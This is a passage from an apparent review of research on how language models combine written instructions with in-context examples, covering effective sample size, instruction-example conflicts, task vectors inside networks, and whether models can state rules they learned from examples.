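Written instructions can also fail in odd ways. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 mini do badly on AIME 2025 while still stating the task. The resulting prompt included an instruction to end with a marked line, a placeholder for the final answer, and trivia about honey and the Nile. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder instead of giving its answer. One example with a real number in place of the placeholder would probably have prevented this.

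### Which parts of an instruction do the work

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, tested which parts of instructions models use. They classified the sentences in several hundred task descriptions by what each one conveyed, such as the input, the action to perform, the possible labels or the meaning of each label. Then they removed one kind of sentence from all the descriptions, retrained the model and tested it on new tasks. The table shows results for the largest model, T5-XL, which has 3 billion weights. The score, Rouge-L, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

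| Description in the prompt | Classification | Free-form writing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| None | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| No list of labels | 60.5 | 36.1 |
| No definitions of the labels | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| Neither list nor definitions | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Nothing about the input | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| No secondary details | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Only basic categories and the list of labels | 73.4 | 39.2 |

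For classification, a description with no information about the labels worked no better than no description. When a task used labels that did not appear in training, removing the list of labels lowered scores by about 16 points, and removing their definitions lowered them by 6. With familiar labels such as "Yes" and "No", removing the list made no difference, but removing the definitions lowered scores by 13 points, since the same word can mean different things in different tasks.

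Yin and colleagues also deleted phrases one at a time, restoring any whose removal hurt performance. T5-XL's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1 with only 41% of the text left.

They conclude that descriptions of the input are unnecessary, which fits the two smaller models better than T5-XL, whose classification score fell by 6 points without them. Every prompt also included two demonstrations, which already showed what an input looked like. Two demonstrations can't show all the labels or where one label stops and the next begins, so those had to come from the instruction. A sender that combines examples and instructions should probably use the instructions to list the possible answers and explain the boundaries between them.

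The advice to cut everything else is out of date. These models were tiny, and the largest already used secondary details more than the others. In later tests by Yang, Shi and their co-workers, models often failed to meet conditional requirements that the prompt left out. A sender writing for a current model therefore shouldn't drop such details just because T5 could do without them.

### What developers advise

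OpenAI wrote its guide to reasoning models around its o-series and GPT-4o. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it tells users to try a prompt without examples first and add a few if needed, for instance when the output has complex requirements. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI also advises against writing "think step by step", because these models already do so. In *Prompt engineering*, a more general guide that names GPT-5.5 as a strong default, OpenAI still warns that reasoning models may need different prompts from its other models.

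Anthropic is more enthusiastic about examples. Its *Prompting best practices* calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of Claude's output, and suggests using three to five. An older Anthropic page, *Multishot prompting*, claimed more broadly that more examples improve performance, especially on complex tasks. The AIME results contradict that claim, at least for small reasoning models with long worked solutions. The two companies' current advice is easier to reconcile, because OpenAI is mostly concerned with how a model reasons and Anthropic with what its output looks like, which examples convey well.

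Anthropic also gives a case that suits a written instruction better. A user's program reads the model's replies aloud and can't pronounce an ellipsis, so the replies mustn't contain any. Ten sample replies without ellipses would hardly convey this, because most replies have none anyway. One sentence can forbid them and give the reason, and Anthropic says Claude can generalise from the reason. Similarly, the company with the customer messages might forbid its staff to promise a refund date before Billing has confirmed it. The receiver would take three good replies without a date for replies that didn't need one.

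## How does a model combine a description with examples, and what if they conflict?

A sender can put an instruction and examples in the same message, and the two may conflict. Suppose the company gives customers a credit after an outage. The instruction gives the average credit as €6, but the five past cases below it average €12. The instruction could be out of date, or the five outages could have been unusually bad.

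The usual account of how a receiver should weigh an instruction and examples is Bayesian. The instruction shapes the prior, which is the probability of each possible rule before the receiver sees any examples. The receiver then uses the examples to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

### Finding the concept behind a list

The Bayesian account of in-context learning began with examples alone. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that models acquire the ability by learning to predict whole documents. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts it better if it works out from the opening what kind of text it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept, θ. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same ability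 picks out the concept that fits both lines, and GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In symbols,

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. Each example multiplies the odds, as in Tong and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, so the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one normally shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

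A list of examples is an unusual document, though, because a biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept if each example provides more information about it than the unusual format obscures. They also trained small networks on artificial text, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The proof assumes that a simple random process generated the training text, so it shows how in-context learning could arise but doesn't establish that GPT-3 works this way.

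In that theory, the prior comes entirely from training. The theory can easily include instructions, because "Name each person's nationality" raises the odds of the right concept before the first example, and the examples then adjust those odds.

### What an instruction is worth in examples

For the outage credits, the whole calculation fits on one line. Let m be the average that the instruction gives, x̄ the average of k examples, and n₀ the number of examples that the instruction is worth:

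estimate = (n₀·m + k·x̄) / (n₀ + k)

If the instruction counts as much as ten examples, the receiver should expect an average credit of (10 × 6 + 5 × 12) / (10 + 5) = €8. With fifty examples that also average €12, the estimate rises to €11.

n₀ depends on how much single cases vary and how precise the instruction is. If single credits have a standard deviation σ around their average, and the error in the instruction's stated average has standard deviation τ, then n₀ = σ²/τ². For example, if σ is €6 and τ is €2, then n₀ = 36/4 = 9.

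Nguyen and colleagues extended this idea to a measure that works for any predictor. They define the effective sample size of a description as the number of extra examples a predictor would need, in place of the description, to reach the same average error:

ESSₙ = n* − n

A description's effective sample size is n* − n, where n is the number of examples that accompany the description and n* is the number that gives the same error without it. If an instruction with five examples does as well as fifteen examples alone, its effective sample size is ten. We can calculate this from the model's errors without knowing how the model weighs anything internally.

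An instruction can be described by its specificity, which is how little it leaves open, and its reliability, which is the probability p that it is about the right task. A step-by-step workflow is more specific than "write this report as an accountant", but either one might be outdated or meant for another job.

Their theory covers linear regression, in which the hidden task is a list of d weights that turn d input numbers into an answer. If little else is known about the task, a reliable description of all the weights is worth about n₀ + d + 1 examples before the receiver has seen any. With five weights and n₀ = 100, the description is worth about 106 examples at first and still 103 after the receiver has seen a hundred. A description of only three of the five weights is worth 3.2 examples at first, because the two missing weights cause nearly all the error. Once the receiver has learned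 the missing weights from a hundred examples, the same description is worth 44.

Unreliable descriptions gain even more from examples. Suppose one description in ten is about the wrong task. Without examples, the receiver can't tell which one, and the large errors from the wrong descriptions dominate the average. Raising n₀ from 1 to 100 then raises the effective sample size only from 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 5.9 to 106 for a description that is always right. After the receiver has seen a hundred examples, the unreliable description is worth 83.5 examples, because the receiver can tell whether it applies.

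### Guessing the next number

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models combine the two sources this way by reducing the task to guessing an average. A program picks a hidden mean and draws numbers around it with a standard deviation of 60. The prompt gives that standard deviation, lists a few of the numbers and asks for the next one. With a description, the prompt also says that the mean itself came from a normal distribution, for instance with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. Halving the standard deviation of the mean's distribution would make the description four times as valuable. The test set it to 60, 30 and 10, which make n₀ equal to 1, 4 and 36.

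One prompt in the study lists 548 and 431, which average 489.5. With a description centred on 510 and n₀ = 4, the best answer is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) / 6, or about 503. With n₀ = 36, it is about 509. The reference predictor applies this formula, and the researchers compared it with six models on the same 200 tasks. The models were GPT-6 Sol and the smaller gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. The researchers ran every model except Haiku both with and without reasoning.

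The table shows effective sample sizes for the most specific description, each the median over prompts with one, two and four examples. In the last two columns, one description in ten was about a different task, and the prompt included that probability.

| Predictor | Always right, no reasoning | Always right, reasoning | One in ten wrong, no reasoning | One in ten wrong, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
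| Reference | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34 | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24 | not tested | not tested |

Without reasoning, every model gave the description far too little weight. Gupta and colleagues found something similar with coin flips, where the flips in the prompt outweighed the stated odds. With reasoning, four of the six models came within 0.3 of the reference's typical error of about 9.4. Claude Opus 4.6 gives the cleanest comparison because its two runs differed only in the reasoning setting, while some other models' runs also differed in software or in how the researchers read the answer.

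Of the two models that fell short with reasoning, Haiku did badly mainly when it had a single example, and gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies, such as swapping the weights of the description and the examples. The figures for Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20b with reasoning use the reference's learning curve instead of the models' own, because both models stopped improving after about 32 examples and no number of examples alone could match their results with the description.

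A specific description also has a more accurate mean, so a model could score well by giving every description heavy weight. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by keeping the accurate descriptions but changing the stated standard deviation from 10 to 30. The reference's effective sample size fell from 34.6 to 13.7, and those of Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated precision.

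Informal wording was harder. When the prompt said that the mean was about 510, "give or take" 60, and included four examples, Haiku with reasoning gave the description a weight of 0.72, while the reference would give it 0.20. The phrase doesn't define a probability distribution, so 0.72 isn't strictly an error. But the gap matters because most instructions use phrases like "usually about" without giving a standard deviation.

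### When the instruction may be wrong

When a description may be wrong, the receiver has to judge whether it applies as well as average it with the examples. If the description puts the mean near 510 and the examples are 820 and 790, the description is almost certainly about another task and the receiver should drop it. In the test where one description in ten was wrong, a predictor that kept 90% trust in every description had an effective sample size of only 0.3, compared with 5.0 for the reference predictor, so nearly all of the reference predictor's score came from noticing the mismatches. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 noticed the mismatches when they used reasoning but mostly missed them without it.

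Their success depended on the prompt also saying how the program had picked the hidden mean if the description was wrong (any whole number from 100 to 999, all equally likely). Another version of the prompt gave a 50% chance of error and added only that the mean was otherwise unknown. With that version, most of the models split their trust about evenly, whatever the examples showed. When Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing information, the share of replies close to the reference's answer rose from 15% to 98% for Opus 4.6 and from 10% to 90% for GPT-6 Sol. A sender that suspects its rule may be out of date should therefore also say what applies if it is.

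Models seem to learn during training how much to rely on a description. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on the regression task, some with descriptions that were always right, and then tested these networks with one wrong description in ten. With six or more examples, the networks did worse with the description than without it, because they kept following it even when the examples contradicted it. Networks trained with one wrong description in a hundred did not have this problem.

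### Notes about a filing policy

The same paper includes a test much closer to sorting customer messages. Each message has six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requests a payment, concerns travel or has a deadline within a day. A hidden policy sends a message to folder A only if two specific properties have the required values, so there are 60 possible policies. The receiver sees a note about the policy and some sorted messages, then gives the probability that each of four new messages belongs in A.

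A broad note names one of the two properties, which leaves 20 policies possible. A specific note states one requirement in full and names the other property, which leaves two possible. An unreliable note is a specific note with a warning that it has a 50% chance of being wrong. The table gives the effective sample size of each note, with reasoning on.

| Note | Sorted messages in the prompt | Reference | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
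|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 or less |
| Broad | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Broad | 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Specific | 0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Specific | 2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Specific | 4 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Unreliable | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Unreliable | 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Unreliable | 4 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The broad note has no value by itself, because a quarter of the possible policies send any given message to A with or without it. With two sorted messages, the note is worth 1.4 more. Two messages also triple the specific note's value, because one payment request that went to A settles the only point the note leaves open. In this test, a few examples made every note more valuable, as in the theory for partial and unreliable descriptions.

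GPT-6 Sol's effective sample size of 26.1 is misleading. The model did about as well with the note as the reference did, but it learned slowly from examples alone once it had more than sixteen, so it would have needed many more to make up for losing the note. Effective sample size compares an instruction with a particular receiver's ability to learn from examples, so an instruction looks more valuable when the receiver learns poorly from them.

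These results cover small artificial tasks with rules that a program can list. Nguyen and colleagues left Opus 4.6 out of the filing test because it wrote out its working even with reasoning switched off.

### Contrary replies in the conversation

In the number test a receiver could compromise between the two sources, but many conflicts allow no compromise. If the instruction is to answer in Russian and every example is in French, the receiver has to choose. Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models on such conflicts in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. The user gives an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The transcript then shows 1 to 50 questions that the model appears to have answered with "EU", and the researchers record how it answers the next one. Other instructions set the language of a translation, a programming language, or a casual or formal persona.

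Every model eventually stopped following some of the instructions, but the models differed widely in how often they followed them. With fixed answers like "USA", Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time on average, and still did so 95% of the time after fifty contrary replies. Qwen3 235B averaged 1% and fell below 50% after a single contrary reply. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 49%. Scores on a standard test of scientific reasoning did not predict which models would keep following the instructions.

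Models followed the instruction 43% of the time on average when the task called for a full response, and 27% when it called for a fixed answer. Camassa and Shiller looked for the reason with two extra tasks on three models. In one, the model read each question and labelled it "science" or "humanities", and it abandoned the instruction about as easily as in the "USA" task. In the other, it wrote a few sentences of facts unrelated to the question, and it kept to the instruction at least as well as in the translation and persona tasks. So the variety of the earlier replies seems to matter more than whether the model has to think about the question. A receiver that answers only "Billing" or "Support" is therefore more likely to abandon its instruction when the examples conflict with it.

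The content of the instruction also mattered, at least for some models. Opus 4.6 followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when the required sentence was true or agreed with its training (such as "I love being helpful"), and 6% of the time when it was false or conflicted with its training. For Llama 3.3 the difference was one percentage point. In Bayesian terms, Opus started with a prior about what it would be asked to write, and the instruction had to outweigh that prior as well as the replies.

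Reasoning helped here too. With fixed answers, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 17% of the time without reasoning and 64% with it. Hermes-4 70B, an open model, went from 2% to 68%. But Hermes sometimes reasoned correctly that the instruction still applied, then wrote the pattern's answer anyway. Asking a model what it will do isn't a safe check either. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction only 14% of the time.

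Camassa and Shiller count following the instruction as success, which is reasonable for a rule that says "always". But a receiver might read fifty uncorrected replies as a sign that the user had changed their mind, and in the main test the models weren't told that someone else had written the replies. Most senders wouldn't create such a sharp conflict by accident, but accidental conflicts do happen. On the snarks task, PaLM 2 likewise copied examples without reasoning, although the prompt told it to proceed in stages.

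### One sentence that undoes a definition

An instruction can lose its effect even when nothing directly contradicts it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026), a prompt tells Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 Alibaba model, to read one word as if it were another, such as "letter" as "mouse". The model then completes a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 word pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the newly assigned word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

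The researchers then put one more sentence, without comment, between the redefinition and the test. A sentence that used "letter" where "mouse" belongs changed little, since it agreed with the redefinition. A sentence that used "mouse" where "letter" belongs reversed the effect, and so did an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs, even though it gives no instruction. An ordinary sentence about a letter only weakened the effect. Without a redefinition before them, the same sentences had almost no effect.

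If the company's instruction says that "refund" includes account credit, one example that uses "refund" only for money returned to a card could override the definition. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* covers a different conflict, in which faulty labels made examples contradict each other, while the label in the refund example might be correct. The study covers only one model, which has 14 billion weights and answered without reasoning, and it gives no evidence that a stronger receiver would be misled as easily. But a sender can remove the risk by checking that its examples use words as its instruction defines them.

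### Where the task sits inside the network

A model might turn instructions and examples into the same internal summary of the task, or it might reach the right answer by separate routes. Researchers can't tell which from behaviour alone. They can look for such a summary in the network's internal state, a long list of numbers, called a vector, that each layer reads and adds to. They can also change that state directly, which is called activation steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses one Bayesian model for both steering and learning from the prompt.

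Todd and colleagues introduced a method in 2024 for finding the vector that carries a task. It starts from a prompt with examples such as Japan → Tokyo and Chile → Santiago, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on a hundred prompts that it answers correctly, and average what each attention head writes at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer conveys the task.
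3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Take the 20 heads with the largest rises across all tasks, and add up their averages for the task in question.

The score in step 3 is

effect(head) = p(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct | shuffled prompt)

and the sum in step 4 is the function vector. To test it, researchers add it to the model's internal state about a third of the way through the layers, while the model reads a prompt that says nothing about the task. If the model now answers "Cairo" to "Egypt", the vector carries the task of naming capitals.

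Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method to instructions. They replaced the examples with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city", and the shuffled prompts with text that conveys nothing about the task, including instructions for other tasks. They tested about fifty simple tasks on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In the best models, adding the instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction and no examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Instructions, like examples, therefore produce a compact representation of the task inside the model.

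The traces for instructions and examples came from mostly different attention heads. The top 20 heads for each had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. This overlap is small but more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The effect of examples was also concentrated in fewer heads than the effect of instructions.

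Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one, as expected if each carries something the other lacks. But Davidson and colleagues found that, for some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. Part of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger push in the same direction, though they did not measure how much. The instruction vector was weak on prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers, where the example vector did well.

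Instruction-following seems to develop late in training. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training, the instruction vector improved with supervised training on good responses and again with training on human preferences, but hardly changed in the final reinforcement-learning stage. Example vectors worked well from the start. Instruction vectors from finished models could also steer some of the corresponding base models, so those base models could already use the signal even if they didn't produce it well.

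These findings don't rule out a common summary. The method looks for a particular kind of vector, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that another method might find such a summary. They also dropped several classification tasks whose answer format is hard to guess without examples, and instructions and examples probably differ most on those tasks.

A model could process instructions and examples by separate routes and still weigh them almost perfectly, as Nguyen and colleagues found, because a model that reasons can combine them in its chain of thought. But a note and a set of examples with the same effective sample size aren't interchangeable. With the specific note about payments and no sorted messages, the receiver knows that every message without a payment request goes to B, and has to guess about the rest. Three or four sorted messages without a note give a similar average error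 but leave it somewhat unsure about nearly every message. A company that mainly wants to keep ordinary mail out of folder A should send the note, even though the average error is about the same.

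## Can a model write down what it learned from examples?

If a model could always state the rule it follows after reading examples, it would never need to send the examples to another instance. It could read two hundred corrected messages and send a paragraph describing the company's practice. Researchers have tested this ability since 2022, and the results depend heavily on the model and the kind of skill.

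### Turning five examples into an instruction

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, asked models to describe a task from five demonstrations. In their prompt, someone gave a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend wrote an output for each. The prompt lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", and the model finishes the sentence. For pairs such as "Sorry I messed up" → "I apologise for my wrongdoings", one model wrote "translate the inputs into more formal language". The 24 tasks ranged from taking the first letter of a word to deciding which of two events caused the other.

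To score an instruction, the researchers gave it to a model without any examples and measured how well the model did the task on a hundred new inputs, which they call execution accuracy. InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, carried out all the instructions, whoever had written them. The instructions it wrote itself scored 43.6 on average, which is 65.7% of the 66.4 scored by instructions that people wrote from five examples. The original GPT-3's instructions scored 6.5, or 9.8% of the human score. It often wrote no instruction, only a phrase like "The friend's output was:". The smaller models of both families did about as badly.

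### Measuring the gap

These scores show how good the instructions were, but not how much the model lost by writing them. For that, we need to know how well the model does the task from the examples themselves:

gap = accuracy from the examples − accuracy from the model's own description of them

Ideally, both accuracies come from fresh instances of the same model on the same new inputs. Honovich and colleagues also reported each model's score on each task when given five examples, and averaging those scores over the 24 tasks gives a rough estimate of the gap.

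| Writer | From five examples | From its own instruction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 63.4 | 6.5 | 56.9 |
| InstructGPT | 70.9 | 43.6 | 27.3 |

Given examples, GPT-3 could do most of the tasks that InstructGPT could do, but it could describe almost none of them. InstructGPT carried out the instructions GPT-3 wrote, so weak execution can't explain GPT-3's low score on writing instructions.

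People's descriptions scored 4.5 points below the examples, which is roughly what the examples conveyed and ordinary descriptions did not. InstructGPT's descriptions scored another 22.8 points lower, so a human writer could have avoided most of the loss. These scores are averages, and on some tasks InstructGPT had little skill to write down. It named the second letter of a word correctly only 34% of the time from examples, although all five people who saw examples of that task described it correctly.

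On other tasks, InstructGPT could do the task from examples but described it wrongly. It turned active sentences into passive ones perfectly from examples, but 98% of the instructions it wrote for that task were only to reverse the order of the subject and the object. A receiver that follows this instruction turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". When the task was to give a word's opposite, InstructGPT scored 83% from examples, but 60% of its instructions were "Reverse the input", which led the receiver to spell the words backwards.

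A bad description can also go unnoticed if the receiver already knows the task. For plurals, the most common instruction was to add an "s" to each word, yet the receiver recognised the task and turned "life" into "lives". A receiver can't correct an instruction this way when the rule is private, like the division between "Desk 4" and "Desk 7", so a small gap on familiar tasks may not carry over to private ones.

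### Rules that models follow but cannot state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) judged the descriptions directly in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* The rules were very simple, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input was five words or digits, and the prompt held 64 examples labelled "True" or "False". Half of the examples included alterations, such as a misspelling or a change of capitals, to make clear whether, for instance, "DOG" counts as "dog".

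For each model, the researchers picked the three rules it applied most accurately. They then asked the model to choose each rule from two statements and, separately, to state it in its own words. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Sorting ordinary inputs | Sorting altered inputs | Choosing the rule from two | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
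| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 did no better than chance at recognising the right statement, so its trouble wasn't phrasing. GPT-4 always recognised the right statement, but in more than a quarter of cases it failed to write the statement itself. Some of its failures may therefore come from the search for a rule or from the wording.

Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten kinds of rule with over 90% accuracy, including on altered inputs. It never stated a rule correctly in 200 attempts. Further training on correct explanations of the other rules raised its success rate above zero for only three of the ten. Training a model to answer only "True" or "False" may have damaged its ability to write a sentence about the task, so the test with examples in the prompt is closer to a sender's situation.

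Sherburn and colleagues point out that even a correct statement of the rule doesn't prove that a model has reported its own process, since it might just have written the most plausible rule for the examples. This matters less to a sender than to someone who wants to know how the model works, because the receiver only needs a rule that gives the right answers.

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao et al., 2024) found a gap between applying a rule and stating it in somewhat newer models too. Its rules change lists of numbers, for instance [A, B, C] → [B+C, B+C, C]. A model reads five examples and must either state the rule or give the output for a new list. With lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 gave the right output 79% of the time and the right rule 44% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 68% and 41%. The gap sometimes vanished. For example, on lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 stated the right rule slightly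 more often than it gave the right output (46% against 42%).

Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a wrong rule can give a right answer. Doubling a number and adding one gives the same result as adding four when the number is 3. To check that models weren't just guessing outputs, Li and colleagues corrupted one example out of three, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks. That rules out lucky guesses, but not wrong rules that agree with the right one on a particular input.

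Another comparison comes closer to measuring the gap defined above. GPT-4o answered directly in one condition, and wrote a rule and applied it in another. In the third, it drafted five rules at a time, tested them on the examples and revised the best one for up to three rounds.

| Form of the problem | Direct answer | Through one written rule | Through tested rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 76% | 56% | 79% |
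| Everyday situations, such as trades | 72% | 57% | 80% |
| Program code | 46% | 42% | 60% |
| Letter strings | 70% | 65% | 67% |

GPT-4o scored 4 to 20 points lower when it wrote a rule and relied on it. Testing the rules on the examples removed the loss in three of the four forms, but on letter strings it recovered only 2 of the 5 lost points. GPT-4o wrote and applied each rule itself, so these runs don't show how a fresh instance would do with the rule alone. But they suggest that much of the apparent inability to state a rule is a failure to check the first draft.

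Some of the skill may not involve a rule. Li and colleagues found that models relied on examples close to the new input. Given [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], a model can answer [3, 4, 7] by adjusting the earlier output, without working out the rule that produced the 10s. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o scored 66% when the examples were random, 84% when they were all close to the new list and 49% when they were all far from it. A sender that works this way has no general rule to write down, because its skill consists of the examples and the ability to tell which one is nearest.

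### Lessons from past attempts

Real work rarely has a rule as short as "contains a digit". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested whether models can turn records of their own attempts into useful written advice on ordinary benchmarks. They used three models of about 8 billion weights (Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) and five tasks:

- competition mathematics (MATH500)
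- questions that need several documents (HotpotQA)
- following precise constraints (IFBench)
- finding the name between two given names in a long list (MiddleMatch)
- completing errands across several apps (AppWorld)

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods of writing the advice against two simple prompts. GEPA rewrites an instruction based on an analysis of failures. TF-GRPO compares five attempts at the same question and adds the lessons to a pool. ACE keeps a growing list of short tips and records how helpful each has been. One simple prompt contained only an instruction to solve the problem step by step, and the other added three of the model's own successful attempts, picked at random, with their reasoning.

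The best of the three methods beat the better simple prompt by more than a point in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Only 5 of those gains were statistically significant, and choosing the best method after seeing the test scores biases the comparison in the methods' favour. Two of the five were on IFBench, where nearly all of the difference came from GEPA's starting prompt. With Gemma 4, GEPA's final instruction scored 1.2 points lower than the prompt it started from.

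Using the successful attempts as examples raised the score above that of the step-by-step prompt in 7 of the 15 combinations and lowered it in 8. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Task and model | Step-by-step prompt | Three successful attempts | Best written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiddleMatch, Qwen3 | 31.3 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| MATH500, Gemma 4 | 67.7 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| HotpotQA, Ministral 3 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 31.3 |
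| IFBench, Gemma 4 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 46.7 |
| MiddleMatch, Ministral 3 | 62.0 | 49.5 | 71.4 |
| MATH500, Ministral 3 | 87.5 | 68.1 | 88.3 |

In the top two rows, the gap is positive, so the written advice lost something that was in the attempts. In the other four, the gap is negative, so a receiver did better with the advice than with the examples. On MATH500, about 15% of Ministral 3's answers matched the answer to one of the examples instead of the new problem. When the researchers replaced the random attempts with longer ones on similar problems, that share rose to 64% and accuracy fell to 26.5%. Written advice doesn't contain another problem that the receiver could answer by mistake. A negative gap therefore reflects the harm from reading the examples more than the quality of the writing.

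Much of the successful advice concerned the form of the answer. Ministral 3 lost points on HotpotQA by giving long answers that contained the right one, and the methods repeatedly produced reminders to be brief. Gemma 4 often failed to put its mathematics answers in the required box. When a stronger model extracted the answers from Gemma 4's failed attempts, TF-GRPO's gain on MATH500 shrank from 6.1 points to 1.5. The models had mostly restated a requirement from the original prompt more firmly, and this had helped.

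The methods also gained less when a model's mistakes were more varied. Zhang and colleagues had a larger model name the cause of each failure in one sentence, then measured how many distinct causes a sample of failures contained. The correlation between this number and the methods' gains was −0.5. MiddleMatch, whose questions all follow one template, had the fewest kinds of failure, and AppWorld had the most. Most of the variation came from the task, so the correlation rests largely on differences between five tasks, though it remained in an analysis that controlled for the task, starting score, model and method. The result is also what one would expect, since a sender can sum up forty corrections of the same misunderstanding in one sentence but may need forty sentences if the misunderstandings are all different. The lessons in the pools of TF-GRPO and ACE stayed about as varied from one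 round to the next, which suggests that the models weren't finding the principles behind them.

Having a larger model write the instructions helped in some cases. When Qwen3 with 32 billion weights wrote GEPA's instructions for the 8-billion version on MiddleMatch, the smaller model's score rose from 42.3 to 60.4, about what the larger model scored with the step-by-step prompt. But on MATH500 and HotpotQA, larger models sometimes wrote worse instructions than smaller ones. Gains from the methods were no more reliable in Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion weights, or across five generations of small Qwen models. None of these tests used a leading model of 2026 to write the instructions.

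### People who know the answer but lack the words

People have the same difficulty when they can't refer to the features that matter. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), 208 pairs of people played a game in which a learner moved a figure around a screen to collect objects worth +1 or −1 point. An object's value depended on its colour, its shape and whether it was solid or hollow. The learner saw these features but not the values, and the teacher saw both. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent messages or played the round again while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

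Language worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. A teacher could write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", while a learner who watched a demonstration had to work out which features mattered. Learners taught by demonstration tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. For instance, they might see a teacher collect mostly triangles and conclude that all triangles were good.

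In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colours, shapes and fillings from half the teachers, who could still see which objects were worth collecting. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because a teacher could still collect the right objects. Written teaching became much worse, because these teachers could only write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which doesn't help on the next screen.

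In an earlier version of the game, reported in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), written messages gave learners no benefit when the teachers did not see colours and shapes. These learners averaged 59 points, the same as players with no teacher. Learners whose teachers gave demonstrations under the same condition averaged 105.

A teacher who can't see the colours resembles a sender with tacit knowledge. Both can pick the right answer every time but can't name the feature that makes it right. Such a sender can copy out examples without losing anything, but its written instruction may help very little. The comparison is imperfect because the human teachers could watch their learners make mistakes for ten rounds, while a sender may get to send only one message.

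### Tacit knowledge or poor writing

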